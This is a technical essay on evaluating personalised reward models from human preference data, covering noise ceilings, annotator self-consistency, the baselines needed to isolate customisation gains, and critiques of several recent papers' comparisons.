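One can estimate noise by showing people the same pair twice. If each answer flips independently with probability 10%, the two answers match when neither flips or when both do:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

When asked the same question twice, the person gives the same answer 82% of the time, but a perfect model of that person predicts their answers with 90% accuracy. Self-consistency is lower because noise affects both of the person's answers but not the model's prediction.

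Here is the worked case at three noise levels. The last column is the chance that two random users give the same answer.

| Labels that flip | User-blind ceiling | User-aware ceiling | Room | Self-consistency | Agreement between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0% | 100% | 12.0 points | 100% | 85.6% |
| 10% | 80.4% | 90% | 9.6 points | 82% | 72.8% |
| 20% | 72.8% | 80% | 7.2 points | 68% | 62.8% |

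When 10% of labels are flipped, users agree with each other 72.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate among InstructGPT's training labellers. Even so, a model that doesn't know who the user is could reach 80.4% accuracy, and a customised model could reach 90%.

If every pair is equally noisy and a person repeats their own choices at an agreement rate a, the accuracy ceiling is (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. For a = 0.82, this gives 0.90. Real pairs aren't equally noisy, which lowers the ceiling. In the extreme case, a person has a firm preference on 64% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Their agreement rate is still 82%, but the ceiling is now also 82%, because no model can predict the random choices better than chance. The ceiling therefore lies between the agreement rate and the result of the formula.

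Agreement between different people bounds the user-blind ceiling in the same way. For the screen designs, with 62.4% agreement, the ceiling is between 62% and 75%, so a user-blind model that scored 70% there would be doing well. For InstructGPT's training labellers, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

Papers sometimes treat the rate at which annotators agree as the ceiling on accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound and concludes that its model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. By the bounds above, the ceiling for predicting one expert's choice could be as high as 83%, which would leave the model 17 points short instead of 6.

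We also can't use the agreement rate between people to estimate how much customisation could add, because noise and differences in taste both lower that rate. The next table shows three populations in which two randomly chosen people agree about 73% of the time.

| Why people disagree | Self-consistency | User-blind ceiling | User-aware ceiling | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only noise: everyone has the same preferences, but 16% of labels flip | 73% | 84% | 84% | 0 points |
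| Only taste: every pair splits users 84/16, and no labels flip | 100% | 84% | 100% | 16 points |
| Both: the worked case with 10% flips | 82% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

To distinguish these populations, researchers need repeat answers from the same people.

### Estimating a ceiling from several judges

When many people judge the same pair, researchers can estimate the user-blind ceiling directly as the share of individuals who agree with the majority. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) estimates it this way at 88.7%, 83.6% and 76.4% on three datasets of paired speech clips, counting only pairs with a clear majority.

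The estimate is too high when there are few judges, because each judge's own vote helps decide the majority. If three people vote by flipping coins, they are unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so each person agrees with the majority 75% of the time on average, even though the true ceiling is 50%. Keeping only pairs with a clear majority adds to the problem, since some majorities are clear by luck. On the speech dataset with the 76.4% figure, the researchers also split each pair's fifteen listeners into random halves, and the halves' majorities matched only 53% of the time.

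*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this circularity on emotion labels by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, computing the ceiling from one and scoring predictions on the other. Preference researchers could do the same with Community Alignment, but not with HH-RLHF or PRISM, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, have one annotator per prompt.

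High reliability for average preferences doesn't set a ceiling on accuracy, because averages over many people can be very stable while individuals still disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026) repeatedly split human judgements of advertisements in chatbot responses into halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 between the halves' averages, but it cautions that this doesn't define a ceiling on performance.

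Majority voting can also make the test labels cleaner. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of the Reddit TL;DR dataset, replacing one labeller's choice with the majority choice of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This helps when testing a shared model but, like filtering pairs by agreement, puts a customised one at a disadvantage.

### How consistent are people with themselves?

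Direct measurements of how often people repeat their own preference judgments are rare, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one. Participants compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to memories about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally rated that response "much better" and 58.6% where they had rated it "slightly better".

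If every pair were equally noisy, 68% self-consistency would mean that 20% of labels flip and that the noise ceiling is 80%. If the noise is uneven, the ceiling could be as low as 68%. With only 75 comparisons from ten people, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points. Participants could also answer "about the same", which seems to have counted as a change, so making them choose one response might have given higher self-consistency. A language model had picked pairs with large differences linked to the user's memories, so they aren't typical of preference datasets.

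Because "slightly better" answers were inconsistent, the researchers tested their reward model only on 291 pairs with a "much better" answer. It reached 72.8% accuracy, against an average of 58.8% for off-the-shelf reward models. Applying the formula to 73.9% gives a limit of about 85%, so there may still be plenty to gain even though 72.8% is close to 73.9%.

PRISM has some accidental repeats, because participants sometimes wrote nearly the same prompt and got nearly the same response. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 such pairs in which the same person had rated both responses. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

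These are changes in scores, and a change in score doesn't always reverse a choice. If one response drops from 80 to 65 while the other stays at 40, the person still prefers the first. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of e, but it does suggest that preference pairs derived from close scores are unreliable.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases where the prompt and response were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", ratings from people who had no real preference, and 14 as preferences that people constructed on the spot. For example, when asked to rate a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one participant scored it 87 the first time and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The classification involves judgement, but it matters for customisation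 because a model can't learn a preference that a person doesn't have, however many pairs that person supplies.

Users with high self-consistency may still disagree because they interpret the instructions differently, not because their tastes differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Each could repeat their own answers every time. A customised model would gain accuracy by learning each annotator's interpretation, although clearer instructions might have removed the difference.

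Wu's experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped, gives another reason to doubt how firmly people hold their preferences. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. On 200 trials, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to detect 91% of these swaps. Someone can overlook a swap and still make the same choice when asked again, so we can't convert the 91% into a flip rate.

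Without repeats, noise is easily mistaken for personal taste. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked language models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared the results with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.43 when the rankings used Elo ratings and 0.04 when they used Bradley-Terry. They take this as strong evidence that users want different models. But the users averaged about 59 queries each, spread over up to 20 models, or roughly six comparisons per model. Rankings based on so few votes would differ from the overall ranking even if everyone had the same taste. Comparing rankings from separate halves of each user's votes would show how much of the difference is noise.

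Collecting repeat annotations doesn't have to take much work. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset of preferences about robots' actions, participants annotated the same 20 scenarios twice so that the researchers could separate individual preference from noise.

### Room for customisation in three datasets

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a shared reward model's accuracy and the consistency of users' own preferences. This is close to the gap between the two ceilings, but the upper limit should be the noise ceiling implied by self-consistency, not self-consistency itself. In the worked case with 10% flips, the best shared model scores 80.4% and self-consistency is 82%, so the definition would give 1.6 points of room instead of 9.6. With 20% flips, it would give −4.8 points instead of 7.2. A badly trained shared model also makes the room look larger than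 it is.

Dong and colleagues also suggest that human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9. They draw an analogy with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how reliable a questionnaire is, for which psychologists consider values of 0.7 to 0.9 desirable. This is only a rough guide, because alpha doesn't measure how often people make the same choice when asked again.

They measured disagreement in three datasets. A pair counts as contested if any user differs from the others, and as highly contested if at least 30% of users differ from the majority. Majority-vote accuracy is how often each user's own choice matched the majority's choice on the same pair.

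| Dataset | Users | Contested pairs | Highly contested pairs | Majority-vote accuracy, lowest to highest user | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 0.51–0.59 | Perfect by construction |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 0.81–0.87 | Unknown |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 0.33–0.93 | Perfect by construction |

Majority-vote accuracy is the highest accuracy a shared model can reach for each user without knowing who the user is, provided that it always predicts the majority's preference. On P-SOUPS, this is barely better than guessing because the criteria come in opposed pairs. If the labels are perfectly consistent, customisation could add more than 40 percentage points for every user, but GPT-4 might label the pairs differently if asked again.

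On Reddit TL;DR there is much less room. If all five workers judged every pair, a contested pair has one dissenter (20% of the users) or two (40%), and only the second kind is highly contested. So 51% of pairs are unanimous, 22% split four to one and 27% split three to two. The user-blind ceiling is

0.51 × 100% + 0.22 × 80% + 0.27 × 60% = 84.8%,

which fits the range in the table. This leaves 15 points for customisation and noise together. If 10% of labels flip, the user-aware ceiling is 90% and the room is about 5 points, or somewhat more, because each worker's own vote helped to decide the majority. It is unsurprising that most of the methods that Dong and colleagues compared scored about the same on this dataset.

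PersonalLLM has the most uneven distribution. Dong and colleagues call anyone with a majority-vote accuracy below 50% a minority user, and User 8, at 33%, is one. A shared model that always sided with the majority would be wrong on two-thirds of this user's pairs, and reversing all its answers would raise its accuracy for User 8 to 67%. User 8 also accounts for much of the disagreement in the dataset. Users disagree on 87% of pairs, and User 8 differs from the majority on 67% of all pairs, which is at least three-quarters of the contested ones.

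Customisation could therefore add up to 67 points for User 8 but only 7 for the user at 93%. Averaging over users hides most of this difference. Raising User 8's accuracy from 33% to 93% would add 7.5 points to the average over eight users, but small improvements for every user could produce the same average gain. Accuracy must be reported for each user to show whether customisation has helped those for whom a shared model is least accurate.

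## Which baselines does a claim of customisation need?

Disagreement between users limits how much customisation can add to accuracy. Researchers measure how much it has added by comparing the customised model with other predictors, called baselines, on the same held-out pairs. Most baselines lack something that the customised model has, and the difference in accuracy is an estimate of how much it contributes.

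| Baseline | What the customised model has that the baseline lacks |
|---|---|
| Chance | Any information at all |
| Surface rule, such as "choose the longer response" | Anything beyond one visible feature |
| Off-the-shelf reward model | Training on this dataset, and information about the user |
| Shared model trained on the same pairs | Information about the user |
| Customised model with its user part set to zero | The user part, which the model had during training |
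| Other-user baseline | The right user's information instead of someone else's |
| Separate model per user | Other people's pairs |
| General language model shown some of the user's past choices | Training on this dataset |
| Oracle | Nothing, since the oracle knows the user's true preference |

### Baselines that don't know the user

Random guessing gets 50% of preference pairs right, but a predictor can often do much better without knowing anything about the person. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers people's values from some of their survey answers and predicts their other answers. Its baseline without personalisation predicts the most common answer to each question, which is the best strategy when the predictor has no information about the person. Researchers can use the same baseline for preference pairs that many people have judged, as long as they leave the tested person's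 own choice out of the count.

A surface rule, such as choosing the longer response, is a baseline for testing whether a simple feature explains the accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues tried two length rules on 66,540 held-out pairs. Choosing the response with more words was right 50.8% of the time, and choosing the one with more characters was right 49.6% of the time. With so many pairs, 50.8% is statistically distinguishable from guessing, but it's too close to 50% to explain much of the accuracy.

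A customised model could still be relying on length. Suppose half the users choose the longer response 70% of the time and the other half choose the shorter one 70% of the time. A single length rule for everyone scores 50%. A rule that predicts each user will choose the length they chose more often in training can approach 70%. This gain comes from customisation, but it requires only one fact per user, so a complicated model that also scores 70% may have learned nothing else.

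An off-the-shelf reward model hasn't trained on the dataset. It may have learned from people who liked long answers, while the annotators in the test mostly like short ones. Training on the annotators' pairs would correct this mismatch even if nobody recorded who made which choice. The customised model's lead over an off-the-shelf model therefore includes everything it learned about the prompts, the responses and the tastes that the annotators share.

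A shared model trained on the same pairs can learn all of this too. In a fair comparison, its only disadvantage is that it has no information about who is judging. The customisation gain is the customised model's accuracy minus the shared model's, and this is the most important comparison for a claim that customisation raises accuracy.

Claims about groups and domains need slightly different baselines. For a model customised to groups, researchers can also fit models to random groups of the same sizes to test whether the real grouping matters. For the legal help desk, a shared model trained on the firm's pairs is already the customised model, so the useful baseline is a model trained on the same number of pairs from other fields. If that model predicts the lawyers' choices just as well, the gain came from extra training and had little to do with law.

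### Removing the user part

Researchers can switch off the user part of the customised model instead of training a second one. Eldagla and colleagues do this by setting the personal deviations to zero, but other designs need a different neutral value. In LoRe, for example, setting all the weights to zero would score every response zero and make every pair a tie, so the average user's weights are a better choice.

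Switching off the user part at test time can exaggerate its contribution. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tested this on a different task, sorting news articles into 15 categories with the help of six items from a user's history. Their model scored 79.4% with the user's own history and 74.5% with the history hidden at test time, a drop of 4.8 points before rounding. But a model trained without histories scored 77.1%, so the histories had added only 2.3 points. The rest of the drop occurred because the first model had learned to depend on the missing histories.

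Comparing the full model with its own shared part can also understate the benefit of customisation. If the user weights absorb some annotators' odd habits during training, the shared part may be better than a shared model trained without user labels, and this comparison would miss that improvement. It's best to compare the full model with both.

### Replacing the user with someone else

The other-user baseline scores Ana's pairs with the model fitted to Ben instead of the one fitted to her. If accuracy doesn't change, her model's predictions don't depend on anything specific to her.

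This can happen even in a model designed for customisation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL, the encoder-based method, can learn to ignore its user variable and act as a shared model. They checked the encoder by creating an opposite for each user, with every choice reversed. On a simple dataset about pets, VPL gave a user and their opposite the same representation when built on one language model, but gave them representations with opposite signs, the correct result, when built on another.

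Swapping users also controls for the effect of giving a model any user information at all, which matters most when the information is text in a prompt. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator that saw no user profile preferred the response written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. Showing the evaluator the user's true profile reduced this to 54.8%, a shift of 7.7 points. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift, so about 3.3 points of it appeared even when the profile was wrong.

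Xu and colleagues therefore report both a "population gain", the improvement over using the average user's representation, and a "user-specific gain", the improvement over using another user's.

The user-specific gain can be much larger than the customisation gain, because using the wrong user's information can lower accuracy below that of a shared model. If Ana and Ben disagree on every test pair and their choices contain no noise, a model using each user's own weights ranks 100% of the pairs correctly. A shared model averages 50% across the two users, and swapping their weights gives 0%. The customisation gain is therefore 50 points, while the user-specific gain, measured against the other-user baseline, is 100 points.

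Another user's history may also be about different subjects. In the news experiment, replacing a user's history with a random person's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while using a similar person's lowered it by 3.6. Romanova and colleagues then built artificial histories from other people's articles, matching the original's categories and approximate content, and these lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Most of the 10.1-point drop therefore reflected the topics in the history. For users seen in training, accuracy was 3.2 points higher with their own history than with a similar person's. For users absent from training, the difference was 0.65 points and could be zero.

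The same problem arises with PRISM because participants wrote their own prompts. Someone who asked about religion and someone who asked about recipes supply different evidence even if their tastes are identical. Researchers can reduce this mismatch by swapping only users who judged the same prompts, which is possible with Community Alignment.

Another option is to shuffle user identities across the preference pairs before training. This keeps the number of user parameters and the amount of data per "user" the same, but each "user" no longer corresponds to a real person. The shuffle has to scatter individual pairs across users. If all of Ana's pairs move to Ben's label and all of Ben's move to Ana's, the two have only swapped names, and the model can learn both people's preferences as well as before.

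### Other ways to use the same choices

A separate model for each user is fully customised but learns nothing from other people's data. If the customised model is more accurate than these separate models, pooling data has helped. This doesn't show that customisation was needed, because a single shared model might beat the separate models too. If the separate models are more accurate, the customised design is probably too restrictive, for example because it has too few shared directions to represent what users want.

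For new users, Dong and colleagues add two simple baselines. One applies the model of the existing user whose preferences are most similar to the new user's. The other briefly trains the shared model on the new user's preference pairs. A more elaborate method should beat both to justify its complexity.

Another baseline is a general language model that predicts a user's choices from a few past choices in its prompt. Comparing a customised reward model with this baseline tests whether the extra training is worthwhile. The test is weak if the language model is too small to use the examples, as Dong and colleagues suspect of the 7-billion-parameter model they tried. Researchers should also run the same language model with no examples and with another user's examples. Otherwise, we can't tell whether a good result comes from the user's choices or from the model's general ability to predict preferences.

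An oracle scores responses with the user's true preference, so it requires simulated users. It shows how much of the remaining error comes from the method. For the simulated users of Eldagla and colleagues, a single shared direction scored 52%, each user's own fitted direction 91% and the oracle 100%. The fitted directions recovered (91 − 52) / (100 − 52), or 81%, of the available gain.

An oracle, a method that has access to users' true tastes, doesn't always score 100%. On a simulated food dataset that Xu and colleagues used, it can't exceed 66% because the simulated users choose noisily. There is no oracle for human users, so an estimate of the noise ceiling has to take its place.

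### Splitting a reported gain

Suppose a paper announces that its customised reward model beats an existing one by 7 points. The full set of results is:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf | 60% |
| Shared, trained on the same pairs | 66% |
| Other-user | 66% |
| Customised | 67% |

The advertised gain splits into two parts:

customised − off-the-shelf = (shared − off-the-shelf) + (customised − shared)

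7 points = 6 points + 1 point.

On 1,000 held-out pairs, the customised model ranks 70 more pairs correctly than the off-the-shelf model. The shared model, which is trained on the same dataset without customisation, ranks 60 more correctly. Training on the dataset therefore accounts for six percentage points of the improvement, and customisation adds one.

Here the other-user baseline equals the shared model's accuracy, so the customised model gains the last percentage point only when it has the right user's information. If the other-user baseline had also scored 67%, the gain would have come from something else, such as extra parameters that improve predictions for everyone. If it had scored 60% while the customised and shared models both scored 66%, the customised model would be using information about the user without predicting any better than the shared model.

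The order of the split matters because fitting personal weights first can count a common taste as a personal one. Suppose we start with the off-the-shelf model, fit only a set of personal weights for each user, and reach 64%. Training the shared part as well brings accuracy to 67%. Customisation now appears to be worth 4 points. But if all the annotators like shorter responses than the off-the-shelf model favours, every user's weights will include that same correction. Measuring the shared model first avoids this error.

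### When a noisy fit hides a real gain

A customised model that fails to beat a shared one doesn't prove that users are alike. Suppose 85% of users prefer longer responses and 15% prefer shorter ones, and each user follows their own preference on 70% of pairs. A shared model that always chooses the longer response scores

0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 30% = 64%.

A model that knew each user's preference would score 70%, so customisation could add 6 points.

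A simple customised model predicts whichever length the user chose more often in training. If it identifies a user's preference with probability q, its accuracy is 0.3 + 0.4q. It beats the shared model only when q exceeds 85%, the share of users who prefer longer responses.

| Training pairs per user | Users whose preference it identifies (q) | Accuracy | Customisation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58.0% | −6.0 points |
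| 5 | 84% | 63.5% | −0.5 points |
| 11 | 92% | 66.9% | +2.9 points |
| 25 | 98% | 69.3% | +5.3 points |

Customisation can help even with five pairs per user, though a team might conclude otherwise from the second row. A stricter rule would predict that a user prefers longer responses unless they chose the shorter one in at least four of the five pairs. It would score 66.1%, a gain of 2.1 points from the same data.

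Many customised models include a penalty that keeps each user's weights close to the shared ones unless the evidence is strong. The model fits noise if the penalty is too weak and can't learn real differences between users if it is too strong. Eldagla and colleagues saw a small drop in accuracy from fitting noise when they estimated each new user's weights from five preference pairs, but the drop was within the margin of error.

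A team that finds no gain should therefore vary the penalty and the number of pairs per user. It can also plant an artificial preference in the real data, as Eldagla and colleagues did, and check that the method finds it. If it does, the method can learn at least some personal preferences from that much data, though it could still miss a weaker one.

### What makes a comparison fair

The shared and customised models should differ only in whether they use information about the user. They therefore need the same backbone (the pretrained language model each builds on) and the same way of turning its output into a score. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, trained two shared models on PRISM with the same backbone. One computed its score from the last token (the last piece of text the model reads) and reached 64.5% accuracy, while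 the other averaged a score over all tokens and reached 59.2%. Four of the seven customised models scored between the two, so comparing them with only the weaker shared model would have shown four gains.

The training pairs must be the same as well, and a dataset's name doesn't guarantee this. Rezk and colleagues point out that the version of PRISM used for PReF contains choices that GPT-4o-mini made on behalf of simulated users, with exactly 50 for each pair of responses. The original contains participants' own ratings, so accuracy on one version can't serve as the baseline for accuracy on the other.

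Testing on unseen users gives the customised model extra data, which is easy to overlook. If 60 new users each supply 50 pairs for fitting their weights, the customised model receives 3,000 pairs that the shared model does not. Adding these pairs to the shared model's training data, without user labels, makes the comparison fair. The test pairs must stay separate in either case.

Both models should also use the same split. Any overlap in responses between the training and test sets favours a trained model over an off-the-shelf one. This inflates the 6 points in the example above, and may also inflate the last point if the user weights help the customised model memorise.

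Equal tuning is harder to arrange. Suppose a team tries three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model's parameters:

| Learning rate | Shared model | Customised model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 66% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 66% |
| 0.001 | 60% | 62% |

The team tunes the customised model, chooses a setting of 0.0001, and uses the same setting for the shared model "to keep things equal". It reports 66% for the customised model and 64% for the shared one. The two-point gain is false, because the shared model also reaches 66% at its own best setting. A fair comparison requires the same effort in tuning each model, even if the best settings differ greatly. Rezk and colleagues trained the part of the model that produces scores with a learning rate of 0.5 for LoRe and 0.0001 for the shared model.

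A model can score higher through luck as well as tuning. Eldagla and colleagues found that changing only the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 3 points in either direction, whereas neighbouring settings differed by only about 0.1 points, so they compared settings using the same starting values. If a team runs the customised model 30 times and the shared model once, the best of the 30 runs will probably score higher even if the two models are equally good.

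When two methods both use information about the user, they should be compared with the same information. If a customised model learns from 50 of a user's past choices and a language model sees only three of them in its prompt, a difference in accuracy could come from the method or from the amount of evidence. Xu and colleagues gave their prompted baseline all the answers that their own model received. The amount of information can also suit one method better than another. Ma and colleagues note that their benchmark has only one query per user, although some customised reward models are designed to learn from several.

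Finally, the model named as the baseline must be the one that was tested. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe failed to load the off-the-shelf model's trained scoring layer and used part of an internal layer instead, so any accuracy computed that way does not measure the off-the-shelf model.

### Is an off-the-shelf comparison enough for a buyer?

One can object that most of these baselines matter only to researchers. A company choosing a reward model wants the one that best predicts its users' choices, and may not care why. If the customised product scores 67% and the alternative 60%, the company should prefer the customised product, whatever explains the 7-point difference.

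This is right if those two products are the only options and the company has tested both on its own users. The comparison then shows which model the company should use. Ma and colleagues' benchmark serves a similar purpose when it ranks off-the-shelf models, though by default it doesn't give them the user's profile.

But a company that has collected enough preference pairs to train a customised model can usually train a shared one too. In the example, the shared model would gain 6 of the 7 points, and the company wouldn't have to store each user's choices, fit the model to new users or maintain thousands of sets of weights. Whether the seventh point is worth the extra storage and work depends on the company, but it can't tell from the off-the-shelf comparison that it has this choice.

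The 7-point gain may also fail to carry over to a company with different users if the seller measured it on a public dataset, because six of those points came from training on that dataset's prompts and annotators. The company would need to repeat the comparison on its own pairs and include a shared model trained on those pairs.

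## What can be concluded when a paper leaves a baseline out?

Few papers on customised reward models report every baseline. Rezk and colleagues observed that earlier evaluations had left out non-personal baselines. If a paper reports a gain but doesn't compare its model with a shared one trained on the same pairs, the gain may be real, but we can't tell how much of it came from information about the user.

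The table below covers six methods. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) customised reward models to four domains. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to recognise an author's writing style. SynthesizeMe (Ryan and colleagues, 2025) writes a short persona for each user from their past choices. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested SynthesizeMe against its own model, which writes new scoring criteria for each user and prompt. *P-CHECK* (Seo and Lee, 2026) generates a checklist instead. The last row covers variational reward factorisation (VRF; Lee and colleagues), which combines an encoder with shared reward functions.

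| Method | Off-the-shelf model | Shared model trained on the same pairs | Other-user or shuffled control | In-context baseline | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain models, Cheng and colleagues | Not in the tables | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| PersRM-R1, Li and colleagues | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |
| SynthesizeMe, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
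| P-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues | Present | Present, but a different type of model | Partly: similar users only | Present | Present |
| P-Check, Seo and Lee | Present | Not among the fine-tuned models in the main results | Other users' responses used in training | Present | Present |
| VRF, Lee and colleagues | Present | Present | Not a listed baseline | Not a listed baseline | Averages over five runs |

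### Domain preferences written by ChatGPT

Cheng and colleagues built the Domain-Specific Preference (DSP) dataset without having people judge the pairs. They took 13,000 instructions from the training data of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and had ChatGPT answer each one as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet, to represent the domains of academy, business, entertainment, and literature and art. They also kept Alpaca's original response as a fifth, "normal" one. When asked for a ten-word sentence beginning "I love", ChatGPT wrote about laughter at one's own expense as the talk-show host and about raindrops on a window as the poet.

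In each domain, that domain's response counts as preferred over the other four. This gives four pairs per instruction, or 52,000 pairs, of which 5% are set aside for testing.

Training has three stages. The first produces a language model, and Cheng and colleagues used two existing ones, LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B. They then trained a general reward model on fewer than 200,000 public preference pairs, and finally continued training it on the pairs from one domain. The accuracies below are for LLaMA-7B.

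| Pairs in the general stage | Academy | Business | Entertainment | Literature and art | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 72.3% | 85.3% | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 80.9% | 78.2% | 88.3% | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| All public pairs | 81.4% | 76.0% | 87.6% | 83.6% | 82.2% |

The general stage therefore adds about 5 points to customised accuracy, although more general data doesn't add more. Customisation also does little harm to accuracy on general preferences. Before customisation, the model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness scored 73.0% on held-out helpfulness pairs and 72.5% on harmlessness pairs. After customisation to business, it scored 70.3% and 73.4%. A business model that skipped the general stage scored only 53.2% and 54.8%.

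These comparisons show how to train a customised model, but they don't measure the customisation gain, because Cheng and colleagues didn't train one model on all four domains' pairs. In this case, we can work out roughly what such a model could score. When the academy response meets the business response, the academy labels favour one and the business labels favour the other, so a model that doesn't know the domain is right half the time. All four domains prefer their own response to the normal one, so the model can get those pairs right every time. Three of each domain's four pairs are of the first kind, which gives a ceiling of

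0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 62.5%.

The customised models average 83.1%, about 20 points higher. But the researchers put this disagreement into the dataset when they chose the labels. The gain shows that a reward model can learn to recognise four writing styles. Finding out whether real managers prefer the manager's style would require data on managers' own choices.

A fifth set of models supports this reading. Cheng and colleagues also trained models to prefer the normal responses, which correspond to no domain. With the same general stage, the LLaMA model scored 92.1% on these pairs, higher than on any of the four domains. The normal responses came from GPT-3 and the others from ChatGPT, so the model only had to tell the two sources apart. On another dataset, in which GPT-4 had rated responses from several language models, its accuracy fell from 90.8% before customisation to 33.1% after,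 probably because it had learned to favour text from the weaker model.

Without the in-context baseline, we can't tell whether the domain pairs were needed. A general language model might do as well if its prompt asked which response a corporate manager would give. Running the model with that prompt on the same test pairs would show whether it does.

### A trained model against untrained ones

Li and colleagues compare PersRM-R1, which they trained on their own dataset, only with models that weren't trained on it. PersRM-R1 is given one text (the exemplar) by an author and scores two responses by how well they match the author's style. The texts are news articles, emails, essays and other writing by 71 people.

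In each pair, the matching response is either another text by the same author or a copy of an existing text with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The other response is by a different author or by a language model, which writes either something random or an imitation of the exemplar. The team trained on about 17,200 pairs from 63 authors and tested on 334 pairs from five others. A second test used 439 pairs from genres absent from training, such as blogs and chat logs.

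| Model | Trained on the style pairs? | News | Mixed genres | New genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three scalar reward models | No | 65–68% | 68–69% | 63–69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 77.6% | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| RM-R1-7B, a reasoning reward model | No | 89.8% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | No | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| PersRM-R1-7B | Yes | 93.8% | 94.6% | 92.3% |

PersRM-R1-7B started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so training added between 16 and 20 points. We can't attribute that gain to customisation. The model may have learned to compare a response with the exemplar, as Li and colleagues intended, but it may also have learned what the matching responses in this dataset look like, whoever the author is.

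The second explanation is plausible because people wrote nearly all the text in the matching responses, while a language model wrote two of the three kinds of mismatched response. If the three kinds are equally common, a model that ignores the exemplar and picks the human text would get two-thirds of the pairs right and, by guessing, half of the rest, for an accuracy of about 83%. It would have no information about the author, yet its accuracy would be higher than the untrained Qwen model's on all three tests.

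Li and colleagues' ablations (tests in which they remove one part of the method) don't distinguish the two explanations, because every version used the exemplars. On news, supervised training alone gave 86.1%, reinforcement learning alone gave 83.7%, and the two together gave 93.8%. Deleting the exemplars from the training and test pairs and retraining the same model would separate the explanations. A score of 83% on news would mean that customisation is worth about 11 of the 16 points, while a score of 93% would mean that it is worth almost nothing.

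The comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct does support a claim about model size, since training brought a 7-billion-parameter model to within about 1.5 points of a model ten times as large that had no such training. The test authors were absent from the training data, so the model can't have memorised their styles. But there were only five of them, and Li and colleagues give no error bars. They also report that showing PersRM-R1 three exemplars instead of one raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points, which is a difference of about one or two pairs on a test of 334.

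### A shared model of a different type

Zhang and colleagues include the shared model that the previous two papers lack. They tested on two parts of PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues made by filtering Chatbot Arena and PRISM for users whose choices seemed suited to customisation. The Chatbot Arena part has 131 users and the PRISM part has 720. The shared model is a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the benchmark's unfiltered pairs. In the table, the ± figures are standard errors over five runs, and 8B and 70B are the sizes of the underlying Llama 3.1 model, in billions of parameters.

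| Model | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no user information | 56.4 ± 2.2 | 57.0 ± 2.1 | 52.0 ± 0.5 | 54.0 ± 0.8 |
| Untrained judge shown past choices | 58.5 ± 1.5 | 58.7 ± 2.1 | 56.2 ± 0.5 | 57.1 ± 0.8 |
| VPL | 58.1 ± 2.6 | 59.0 ± 2.1 | 58.3 ± 0.7 | 59.7 ± 1.1 |
| Shared model | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 71.1 ± 1.7 | 63.3 ± 0.6 | 63.4 ± 0.8 |
| Trained reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 72.1 ± 2.2 | 62.8 ± 0.9 | 63.7 ± 0.7 |
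| P-GenRM | 72.7 ± 1.9 | 73.4 ± 1.7 | 65.3 ± 0.6 | 66.2 ± 0.8 |

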